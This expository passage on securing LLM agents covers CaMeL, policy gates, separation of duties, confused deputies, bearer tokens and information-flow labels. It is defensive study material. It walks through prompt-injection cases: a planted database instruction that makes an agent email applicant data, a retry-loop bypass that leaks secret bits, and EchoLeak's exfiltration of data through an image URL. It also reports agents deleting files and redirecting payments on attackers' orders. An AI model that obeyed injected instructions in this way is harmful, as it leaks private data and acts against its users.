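Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks. *AgentCap* (2026) evaluates a policy gate on the full suite, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones in four settings: banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes.

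Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. They also wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because users must write and maintain the security policies.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved its utility. CaMeL's results are hard to interpret without knowing whether those checks were on. With the checks off, an attacker still can't add actions to the fixed plan, but can redirect a payment by changing a value.

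CaMeL's interpreter has the same role as OpenSSH's monitor, so it also has to be correct. Garby and colleagues found ways to bypass it. One exploits an ordinary retry loop outside the interpreter, which reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret value, so each run's outcome can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated runs can reveal all of it.

Their alternative is an interpreter with machine-checked proofs about how information can move through it. An agent built on it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and its utility was about the same as CaMeL's with the policy checks off. This is good evidence that a privileged part can be both verified and usable, though so far only for banking tasks.

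### When protected agents call each other

An agent often delegates part of its work to other agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL is not enough, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed with three agents. A coordinator takes the user's request, a database agent retrieves records and a notification agent sends messages. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

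The database agent and the coordinator follow their plans, because their privileged models never receive the planted text. The coordinator's plan then puts the summary into the request it sends the notification agent. The notification agent treats that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the whole request and writes a plan with an extra step that emails the applicants' data to the attacker. OpenSSH avoids this mistake because the monitor treats everything from the child as potentially hostile.

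Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. This holds even if every agent is secure by itself. Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and another for data that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read.

On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with the two channels. The extra protection reduced utility, but only modestly for the strongest models. But the researchers used no policies on data, so their system would have let the salary file through. The 0.2 per cent is also an average over the benchmark's attacks, and an attacker who targeted the gap between agents could succeed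 more often. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the study, also helped to create CaMeL.

### Policy gates outside the model

A policy gate checks each tool call before it runs, without splitting the model into parts. The gate corresponds to the monitor in OpenSSH, and the whole model corresponds to the child. The model may read and propose anything, but it has no rights of its own. A gate is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL is, because the agent can still choose each step after seeing the result of the last. However, the gate has no fixed plan to compare the calls with, so its rules alone must determine what the agent may do.

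*Progent* (2025) describes a gate with rules from two sources. General rules always allow harmless read-only tools, and a language model writes further rules for each task and updates them during the work. In tests on AgentDojo, GPT-4o served as both the agent and the writer of the rules. The gate enforces rules consistently, but a rule may still be wrong because a model wrote it. If the model has read hostile text before it updates the rules, it may also treat that text as instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues list safe policy updates of this kind as an open research question.

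*NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate cut the success rate of attacks from 46.5 per cent to zero with a Gemma model and from 44.1 per cent to zero with a Llama model. Across all four settings, the gate let through only three of the harmful calls that the benchmark flagged, all in the travel tasks (one with Gemma and two with Llama).

The benchmark's attack success rate leaves out some harm, though. *NOMOS* also reports that attackers diverted payments to payees the user already knew, and that Llama deleted something on an attacker's orders in nine of the attacked office tasks.

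Benchmarks of this kind are also becoming less informative as models improve. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gate with two current models on 20 attacked banking tasks each, and the attacks failed against both models even without protection. Marking the untrusted text to help the model recognise it made one model worse, with two successful attacks out of 20, though that sample is too small to give a rate. The gate still blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it did so using a simple list of known payees, and any other gate with the same list would have done as well.

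If a model resists a benchmark's attacks, the test shows little about whether the gate would stop a successful one. *Bounded Agents* therefore assumes the model is already compromised. The test harness inserts the attacker's tool call directly, in 609 combinations of user task and attack, and checks whether the gate lets it through. This tests the boundary better because the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

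Where the rules are enforced also matters. A browser agent may have only tools that click and type, and a rule about clicks can hardly distinguish a purchase from a search. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that enforces its rules on the messages the browser sends to websites. Those messages show what a series of clicks is about to do.

### Separating the power to propose from the power to approve

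A gate can fail if the same party proposes an action and approves it. Separation of duties, a rule from accounting, forbids this. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system with four roles. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate rules on them, an executor runs the approved ones and an auditor reviews the record. The agent cannot write to the folders that hold the gate, its rules and the record. The system has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, few enough to meet OpenSSH's condition that people can inspect the privileged part.

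Jing wrote 313 test cases on a Windows computer, ranging from ordinary work to disguised attacks, and assumed that the agent was hostile. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised commands that could run.

| Configuration | Attack success | Legitimate tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
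| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Checking the text of commands helps, but an agent can write the same command in many ways. For instance, it can refer to a protected file by an abbreviated name or delete the file through another programming language. The sandbox blocks many of these variants because it acts on what the command does to the disk. It reduced attack success from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent, so this boundary below the gate provided much of the final protection.

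The 11.1 per cent is six of 54 legitimate tasks. The first count was 11 failures, but five of those were harmless reads that Jing's model of the sandbox had wrongly treated as writes. The gate denied none of the 54. The other six failed because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders, so an administrator could probably recover some of the lost work by making the lists match.

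The 7.7 per cent also comes from that model of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 whose outcome could be attributed to the sandbox, five (7.6 per cent) took effect. The model had also predicted that five of the 94 attacks would take effect, but none of them was among the five that did. In one real case, the sandbox refused deletions outside the working folder on one disk but allowed them on another. The model's overall rate may be about right, but an administrator who used the model to decide which gaps to close would have closed the wrong ones.

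Jing also tested three language models without the gate, giving them only a written instruction to seek approval before dangerous actions. Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8 per cent of disguised attacks and GPT-6 Astra permitted all of them. These figures overstate how often the models allowed attacks outright, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission. He assumed that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. He applied the same rule to the gate, but the comparison is only approximate because the models faced a smaller sample of cases.

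Two bugs in the system show what an approval has to cover. The first version recorded approval of the described action but not of the file that would run, so an agent could get approval, replace the file and run something else. Checking the file's exact contents just before execution raised the share of blocked attacks of this general type from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent. A later version let the agent reuse an old approval, until Jing made each one valid only once. He found both bugs by running attacks, after design review had missed them. The study still needs replication because it is the work of one researcher on one machine.

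*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that applies separation of duties more widely. No party that can write an action may also authorise it, and no process that can read private data may also send it. For example, an agent may edit a build script, but only a human can approve the script, and any later edit cancels the approval. Agents can carry out reversible actions freely. A second model, which has no tools, reviews riskier actions and can refer them to a human.

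Eisenach and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs about the harness and state what each one does not cover. For example, they prove that the harness issues a permission token only when the agent's grant allows it, but they rely on the software's build process to stop anyone forging a token.

### What division leaves open

Attackers can still do harm through permitted actions. The payments in *NOMOS* went to payees on the approved list, and in one travel task the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The written policy did not forbid either action. A narrower rule, such as one that ties each payment to an invoice, would prevent some of this, but somebody has to think of the rule first, and each added rule will also block some legitimate work.

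Writing the rules is hard. *Bounded Agents* needed a separate set of action categories, forbidden combinations and keywords for each of AgentDojo's four settings, and a real company has far more than four. One of the successful attacks in *NOMOS* worked because the compiled rule was weaker than the written clause it came from. Willison, who has spent two decades in application security, doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies, since he has trouble with them himself.

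*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL checks its policies at particular moments and has no natural way to express a requirement about a whole run, such as a rule that the agent must eventually delete every temporary copy it makes.

The hardest cases are tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. A CaMeL program can contain branches, so it can do one thing if an invoice is overdue and another if it is not. Untrusted data can affect which branch runs but can't add a branch. An agent repairing software can't work from a program written in advance, because each error message determines what it should try next. If the privileged model reads the message and writes a new plan, it has read untrusted text, and the guarantee no longer holds. The alternatives are to ask the user at each turn or let an undivided agent do the work with so few permissions that its mistakes would do little harm.

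*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* recommends building agents for limited purposes. The underlying judgement, in a passage reproduced in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on the current class of language models. Later results are consistent with that view. The strongest guarantees apply to agents whose plans are fixed before they read anything untrusted, while a gate that lets the agent choose its next step can guarantee only what its rules cover.

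## Borrowed authority: confused deputies, credentials and tokens

Dividing a program limits what each part may do, but the parts still have to act for one another. For example, OpenSSH's monitor signs messages for a child process that never handles the private key, and a tool can have access that the model calling it lacks. When one program uses its own authority at another's request, the system has to determine whose authority covers each part of the request.

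### The compiler that destroyed the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler kept statistics on which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it update STAT, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write any file in SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output.

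SYSX also contained the billing file, BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence for that directory, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Adding checks to the compiler doesn't work well. Refusing to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX would block anyone with legitimate access to that directory who wanted output there. Refusing to write to BILL by name would mean changing the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Hardy points out that the code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. Finding the problem beforehand would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

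In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources". The user's authority was for the debugging output and the licence was for the statistics, but the compiler had no way to specify which one it was using when it asked to open a file. A confused deputy, then, is a program that meets three conditions:

1. It has legitimate authority that the requester lacks.
2. The requester chooses part of what it does, such as which file it writes.
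3. It uses its own authority for that part when it should have used the requester's.

OpenSSH's monitor meets the first two conditions, since the child supplies the value that the monitor signs. But it is not a confused deputy, because its designers intended the child to obtain signatures this way.

Credential theft involves no deputy, because the thief presents the credential directly and the service responds as it would to the owner. Having too many rights is also a separate fault, although the compiler had it too, since it could write to a whole directory when it needed to write only one file. If the staff had limited the licence to STAT, the billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the destination. Least privilege reduces the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still misuse the rights its job requires.

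### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence was a form of ambient authority, meaning that the rights a program holds apply automatically to whatever it does. When the program names an object, the system looks for any right that would permit the operation.

Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use before it opened a file. This would have prevented the accident, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of permission other than file access.

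Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies an object and permits particular operations on it, so a program cannot use an object just by knowing its name.

1. The staff give the compiler a capability to write to STAT.
2. The user starts the compiler and passes it a capability for the output file.
3. The compiler writes the statistics through its own capability and the debugging output through the user's.

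A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL can't pass the compiler a capability for that file, and typing its name has no effect. The compiler therefore doesn't need to keep a list of sensitive files or check who the user is.

Some faults are still possible with capabilities. A billing clerk who holds a capability for BILL could pass it by mistake, and a bug in the compiler could send debugging output through the capability for STAT. A malicious compiler could ruin the one file the user passed to it. This is still an improvement on Tymshare's original system, where anyone who ran the compiler lent it all their authority.

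Hardy reported that systems built entirely on capabilities performed very well and were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists. He worked for Key Logic, which developed one such system, so this is a developer's view of his own product. He also warned that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Most companies that deploy agents today would be adding capabilities to older mechanisms, since their existing services check accounts and access lists.

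### Agents as deputies

An assistant that several people share is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose an office assistant has its own account, which can read every folder in the company, and an intern asks it to summarise the salary review. The file service receives a valid request from the assistant's account and returns the document. The harness can prevent this by attaching the intern's token to the request, so the file service refuses it.

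Access is harder to control in shared conversations. If the intern's manager asks for the same summary in a group chat that includes the intern, the assistant is allowed to read the document on the manager's behalf, but posting the answer also shows it to the intern. The answer should use only material that everyone in the chat is allowed to read. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask a related question: how to determine the sensitivity of an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, and whether the user may see it.

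Many agents use outside services through a tool server, a program that offers tools in a standard format and makes the calls. Suppose twenty agents share a tool server that holds one GitLab administrator's token. GitLab gives every call an administrator's rights, so only the server's checks prevent an agent that runs tests from deleting a project. GitLab's log also records all twenty agents' actions under one account. A shared package-server credential was also involved in the July 2026 breach at OpenAI. If each agent supplies its own token instead, the server has no authority of its own that the wrong caller could use. A compromised server could still steal the tokens that pass through it.

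Authority can also grow along a chain of agents. A research agent that is only allowed to read a website's code might ask a publishing agent, which can change the live site, to correct a price. If the publishing agent uses its own rights without checks, the research agent has in effect gained the right to change the site. Passing each agent's identity down the chain, as *Agyn* does, shows who made the request, but the publishing agent or the website still needs a rule about what that requester may do.

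Capabilities would help in all three cases, though they are less reliable with a language model than with a compiler. The compiler's code determines which capability it uses for each output. A model chooses among its tools partly based on what it reads, so injected text can lead it to use a legitimate capability for the wrong purpose.

### Bearer tokens

The web's nearest equivalent to a capability is a bearer token, a secret that grants authority to anyone who presents it. Login cookies are bearer tokens, and so are API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service. OAuth, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a user give one program access to an account on another service without sharing the password, and it commonly uses bearer tokens to do this.

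*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) attributes the popularity of bearer tokens to their efficiency, wide applicability and ease of adoption. For instance, a shop can give one to a first-time visitor who has no account. Alternatives based on public-key certificates take more computing power to run and can be hard to deploy.

A capability-based operating system keeps capabilities where programs cannot copy or forge them, but a bearer token is only a string of characters, which an agent can leak into a prompt, a log or a file. A token that covers a whole account also brings back ambient authority, because it permits operations on every object in the account, including those unrelated to the current task.

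Scope, expiry and revocation limit the damage a stolen token can do. Scope is the set of operations and objects the token covers, expiry is the time after which the service rejects it, and revocation cancels it before then. Under OAuth, a program often holds a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. A thief with both may keep access after the first access token expires, until someone revokes them.

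Birgisson and colleagues call revocation a long-standing challenge and list four approaches to it. A service can issue short-lived credentials, require fresh evidence with each request, consult a central record such as a list of revoked tokens, or split a credential into parts that the holder must gather again each time.

### A token that can be narrowed but not widened

A macaroon is a bearer token that any holder can restrict before passing it on. It starts with an identifier and a code that the service computes from the identifier and a secret key, using a function called HMAC. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key.

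To restrict the macaroon, the holder adds a condition, called a caveat, and computes a new code with the old code as the key:

```
code0 = HMAC(service's secret key, identifier)
code1 = HMAC(code0, "project = website")
code2 = HMAC(code1, "operation = read")
```

The holder passes on the identifier, both caveats and code2, but not the earlier codes. The recipient can add a third caveat in the same way. Removing the second caveat would require code1, which nobody can feasibly work out from code2. When the service receives the macaroon with a request, it recomputes the chain from its secret key, compares the final code with the one it received and checks every caveat. All the caveats must hold, so adding one can never expand the access the token grants. Holders can add caveats without contacting the service.

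Suppose that GitLab accepted macaroons and a developer asked a coordinating agent for help with issue 745. The right could shrink as follows.

| Holder | Caveats added before this holder receives it | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | none | everything her account allows |
| Coordinating agent | project = website; time before 17:00 | everything her account allows in that project, until 17:00 |
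| Issue agent | issue = 745; operation = read or comment | read issue 745 and comment on it, until 17:00 |
| Summarising agent | operation = read; time before 14:10 | read issue 745, until 14:10 |

An attacker who takes over the summarising agent at 14:00 can read one issue for ten minutes. Adding a "time before 18:00" caveat would not extend the attacker's access, because the earlier deadline still applies. In slides on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) also says that the earliest expiry time takes effect. An attacker who takes over the coordinating agent gains much more, so the developer has reason to narrow her token before she passes it on.

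A caveat can also require proof from another service, for instance that the user belongs to a certain group or that an auditing service has approved the request. A company could use such a caveat to require a person's approval before an agent deletes anything.

Macaroons have several drawbacks. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it within its caveats, and only the service that issued it can verify it. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over older systems based on authorisation logic are efficiency and ease of adoption. Madden lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them. Somebody must also choose the caveats, and a coordinating agent that can't predict what its helper will need has a reason to make them loose.

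### The theft of the Drift tokens

In 2025, the sales-software firm Salesloft owned Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, a service for storing customer records and support requests. Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. An intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

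*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the thefts, reports that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. The tokens gave access to records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The intruder searched the stolen data for further credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys, which Google concluded were the main aim of the theft.

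Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims and published a detailed account. The intruder first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted secrets into those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them. In a reach graph, each working token in that text was an arrow from the support records to a customer's account.

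In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though some of these may have lost nothing. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact, a count that leaves out victims that had not come forward. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), both put the number of victims in the hundreds, which is probably the safest estimate.

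On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for the connection between Drift and Salesforce. This prevented further use of the tokens but came too late to protect the data, since the last known thefts had happened two days earlier. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect but, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, did not mention the token theft. The two companies contacted Cloudflare on 23 August.

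The theft was also wider than it first appeared. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had used tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email.

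Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by changing its own keys. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, one service at a time. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

The intruder presented valid tokens directly to Salesforce and did not need to trick the chatbot, so Drift was not a confused deputy here. The controls that might have helped are limits on the tokens themselves. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of network addresses. Restricting the tokens to those addresses would have blocked their use from anywhere else, although requests sent from inside Drift's own cloud environment might still have succeeded. Shorter-lived access tokens would have done little, because the intruder also had refresh tokens. If Drift only needed to create support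 cases, a narrower scope would have kept the intruder from reading old ones.

Cloudflare responded by replacing the secrets for its integrations every week. The intruder spent five days inside its Salesforce system before the main export. A weekly change might have interrupted the theft, but only if it fell within those five days and the intruder could not take the new secret from Drift.

### Why broad, shared and long-lived tokens persist

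Broad tokens are convenient because an administrator sets one up once and it keeps working when a task turns out to need another folder. The harm appears only after a compromise, and sometimes in another company's systems. Broad tokens are even more appealing for agents, whose needs are hard to predict. Booth and colleagues treat least privilege for agents as an open question.

Revocation also disrupts work. During the Drift investigation, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, although Mandiant found no evidence of anything beyond limited reconnaissance there. While it was disconnected, Salesloft's customers could not import records from Salesforce, and their forecasts became unavailable or out of date. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce system and then reconnected them with new secrets.

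Administrators are more reluctant to revoke credentials when they can't tell who is using them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that identity frameworks such as OAuth assume predictable software and a single authenticated principal. An agent's action, however, may involve a user, the agent and another agent that delegated the task. If they share a token, the service's log may not show which of them used it, so an administrator can't easily determine whose work would stop if the token were revoked.

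Replacing a shared token with hundreds of narrow ones creates hundreds of secrets to protect. Deriving short-lived tokens from a single parent, as macaroons allow, avoids part of this problem, but the parent token then becomes a more valuable target.

### What the standards leave to implementers

In their February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues propose a NIST project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper is a request for comments and sets no requirements. They are considering several standards with different functions.

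| Standard | What it could do for agents |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | provide a common way to find and use tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | issue and deliver tokens that carry permissions |
| OpenID Connect | convey who has logged in and what they agreed to |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | give running programs cryptographic identities |
| SCIM | create, update and revoke identities across systems |
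| Next Generation Access Control | express detailed access rules, including delegation |

Many tool servers use the MCP protocol, which relies on OAuth to authorise agents. The MCP specification follows OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft when Booth and colleagues wrote. OAuth gives a tool server a standard way to check a caller's token, but the server's developer still has to decide whether the server contacts GitLab with that caller's rights or an administrator's. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that the security of MCP's access controls depends on careful implementation, not on the protocol alone.

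The NIST paper leaves the harder parts of delegation open. It asks how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle actions on someone else's behalf, and how to link an agent's identity to the person who approved its work. It also asks whether permissions can change when an agent gains new tools, and whether an agent's identity should last beyond one task. The first phase excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it will not cover how a shop should treat an unknown customer's agent.

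The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a conference talk by one of its co-authors (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST has released a summary of the comments and is still inviting more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI", for "super intelligence", has replaced "AI". NIST plans to end the project with a practice guide that includes worked examples. For now, implementers have to decide how far to narrow a token before an agent passes it on, and who can revoke it.

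## Information flow: untrusted input, private data and outgoing messages

A narrowly scoped token limits what an agent can do in one service, but most agents hold several tokens and can pass data from one service to another. Suppose an assistant may read its user's email, open the company's files and load web pages. An administrator could reasonably approve each permission, but together they let company data leak. A stranger can send an email that instructs the assistant to find a contract and include its text in a web request, and the assistant has permission for every step.

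To prevent this, a system has to track where data came from and restrict where it may go. Computer scientists call this information-flow control.

### Two rules for agents

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could get the model to process, including incoming email. External communication includes loading an image or showing the user a link, since a web address can carry data. Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products since 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. People who combine tools from different developers have no vendor to do this for them, so he advises them to avoid combining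 all three elements.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta took the name from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which lets the browser's programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

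| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | content an attacker could control | untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | private data | private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | sending data out | sending data out or changing state |
| Counted over | everything the agent combines | one session |
| If all three are present | avoid the combination | supervise the agent or start a new session |

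The rules give different results for a maintenance agent that reads public bug reports and can delete the company's servers, but has no private data and can't send anything outside. The agent lacks the trifecta because it has no data to steal, but it has all three of Meta's properties, so Meta's rule would not let it run unsupervised. Meta's rule gives the better answer, since a hostile bug report could lead the agent to delete a server. Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomed the addition of changing state.

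They can also disagree because Meta counts properties within a session. Suppose an assistant reads web pages in the morning and saves notes. In the afternoon, in a new session, it reads the notes and the payroll and sends email. Someone who checked the sessions separately might find only two properties in each. But if the notes contain text that a stranger wrote, the afternoon session has all three. Nobody can tell this from the notes unless the system recorded where they came from.

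### Labels for secrecy and trust

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules for US Air Force computers that held documents at several levels of classification. Under these rules, a program may read data only at its own level or below, and write only at its own level or above. The write rule guards against programs with hidden hostile code. If a cleared user runs such a program, it can read secret files but can't copy them into a public one.

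Kenneth Biba reversed the two rules to protect integrity, which here means that only sufficiently trusted sources have influenced a piece of data. A program may not read anything less trusted than itself or write to anything more trusted. In one of Biba's variants, the program may read anything, but its trust level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. This variant suits agents better because they have to read web pages and strangers' email.

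Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave such rules a common mathematical form. Every file, message and program has a label, and the designer states which labels may flow to which. Any two labels must have a least upper bound, the least restrictive label to which both may flow. When a program combines two inputs, its output gets the least upper bound of their labels. A set of labels with these bounds and the corresponding greatest lower bounds is called a lattice.

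For an agent, each label can be a pair (*s*, *t*), where *s* is the level of secrecy and *t* the level of trust. The rules are then:

```
(s1, t1) may flow to (s2, t2) only if s1 ≤ s2 and t1 ≥ t2
combined label of two inputs = (max(s1, s2), min(t1, t2))
```

Data can become more secret or less trusted as it moves, but not the reverse. Anything a language model has read may affect anything it writes, so the safe label for its output is the combined label of its whole context. CaMeL avoids some of this broad labelling by tracking labels for individual values.

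### Labelling a task by hand

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a supplier's published prices with a confidential budget, record an order and email the supplier. This example needs only two levels of secrecy (public and finance) and two of trust. The agent reads the first three items below and can write to the last three.

| Item | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | public | trusted |
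| Supplier's web page | public | untrusted |
| Budget file | finance | trusted |
| Email to the supplier | public | untrusted |
| Order system | finance | trusted |
| Scratch folder | finance | untrusted |

The agent's label depends on what it has read so far.

| What the agent has read | Agent's label | Where it may write |
|---|---|---|
| Request | public, trusted | email, order system, scratch folder |
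| Request and web page | public, untrusted | email, scratch folder |
| Request and budget | finance, trusted | order system, scratch folder |
| Request, web page and budget | finance, untrusted | scratch folder |

Once the agent reads the web page, it can no longer use the order system, because a stranger's text could influence the order. Once it reads the budget, it can no longer email the supplier, because the email could reveal the budget. After reading both, it can write only to the scratch folder.

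Label creep occurs because each thing the agent reads can make its label more restrictive but never less, so in a long session the agent may end up barred from writing almost anywhere. Clearing the context resets the label, but the agent loses what it has learned. A passage Willison quoted in October 2025 describes the same dilemma for stored conversations, which keep any contamination along with the useful history.

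### Where the labels are stricter

The labels forbid two combinations that Meta's rule allows. One is properties B and C alone, as when an agent reads the budget and emails the supplier without reading anything untrusted. Bell and LaPadula's rule forbids the email because they assumed that the program might be hostile from the start, whereas Meta's rule relies on an agent behaving properly if it has read only trustworthy text. Meta says that its rule is not sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes. Bell and LaPadula's rule would prevent a leak whether the agent was attacked or made a mistake, but it would also stop the agent sending even a harmless email after opening a confidential file.

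The other combination is A and C, as in an agent that reads public comments and edits a help page customers rely on, but has no access to anything private. Biba's rule forbids this because untrusted text could change a trusted page. Meta's diagram, as Conffab reproduces it, marks every pair as "Safe". Willison later objected that this pair can still cause harm, but noted that an exception for it would spoil the simplicity of Meta's rule.

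### Declassification

Strictly enforced labels would rule out many ordinary systems. A login page that reports a wrong password reveals something about the right one, and a company that publishes its total wage bill reveals something about each salary. Designers therefore allow trusted steps to lower the secrecy level of data, which is called declassification. Raising the trust level of data, for instance after a person has checked it, is called endorsement.

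In the ordering task, someone in finance could read the draft email and release it. Alternatively, a small program could release only the answer to one question, such as whether the supplier's price is within the budget. A single yes or no reveals little, but a supplier who can quote a new price after each answer can halve the range of possible budgets each time. If the budget is a whole number of pounds below one million, 20 answers are enough to find it, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

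A declassification rule has to limit what the released data contains, how often data is released and who can trigger the release. The lattice gives no guarantee about declassified data, so every exception needs its own justification.

### EchoLeak: a flow from private files to a stranger

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using its user's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data through it by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the path the data took:

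1. The outsider's email arrived in the user's inbox. Its label would be public and untrusted.
2. The user later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material. The label of its context was now private and untrusted.
3. Following the email, Copilot put private data into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The user's software loaded the image automatically, and a Microsoft service passed the request on to the outsider's server.

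The last flow, the image request, should be forbidden. Showing the user the answer is legitimate because the user is allowed to read the data, but an image request sends a message to whoever runs the server, so its label is public. A system that enforced labels would have displayed the text and refused to load the image.

Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove external links, and an allowlist of domains from which the browser could load content. These controls checked the text's wording and the link's format and domain, but not whether the link contained private data. The request got past the allowlist because an allowed Microsoft service could contact outside servers.

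Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, reporting no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Willison's list has examples from as early as 2023, although Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot leak, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. It followed a similar path, but the user had to click a link.

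A list of trusted domains can also become unsafe without anyone editing it. An undated O'Reilly article describes ForcedLeak, a 2025 flaw in Salesforce's agent platform. One domain on Salesforce's allowlist had expired, and researchers registered it for about five dollars. Data sent there appeared to be going to a trusted destination.

### Content that carries a compromise onwards

EchoLeak broke a secrecy rule, but an integrity failure can spread much further because other people and agents may rely on what the compromised agent writes.

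Software can carry the effects of untrusted input to its users. Willison (2026) reported a weakness at Cline, a coding agent, in which a prompt to the agent that sorted incoming issue reports could compromise production releases. Biba's rule would forbid this flow from input that anyone could influence to releases that users trusted, unless a trusted step checked it first.

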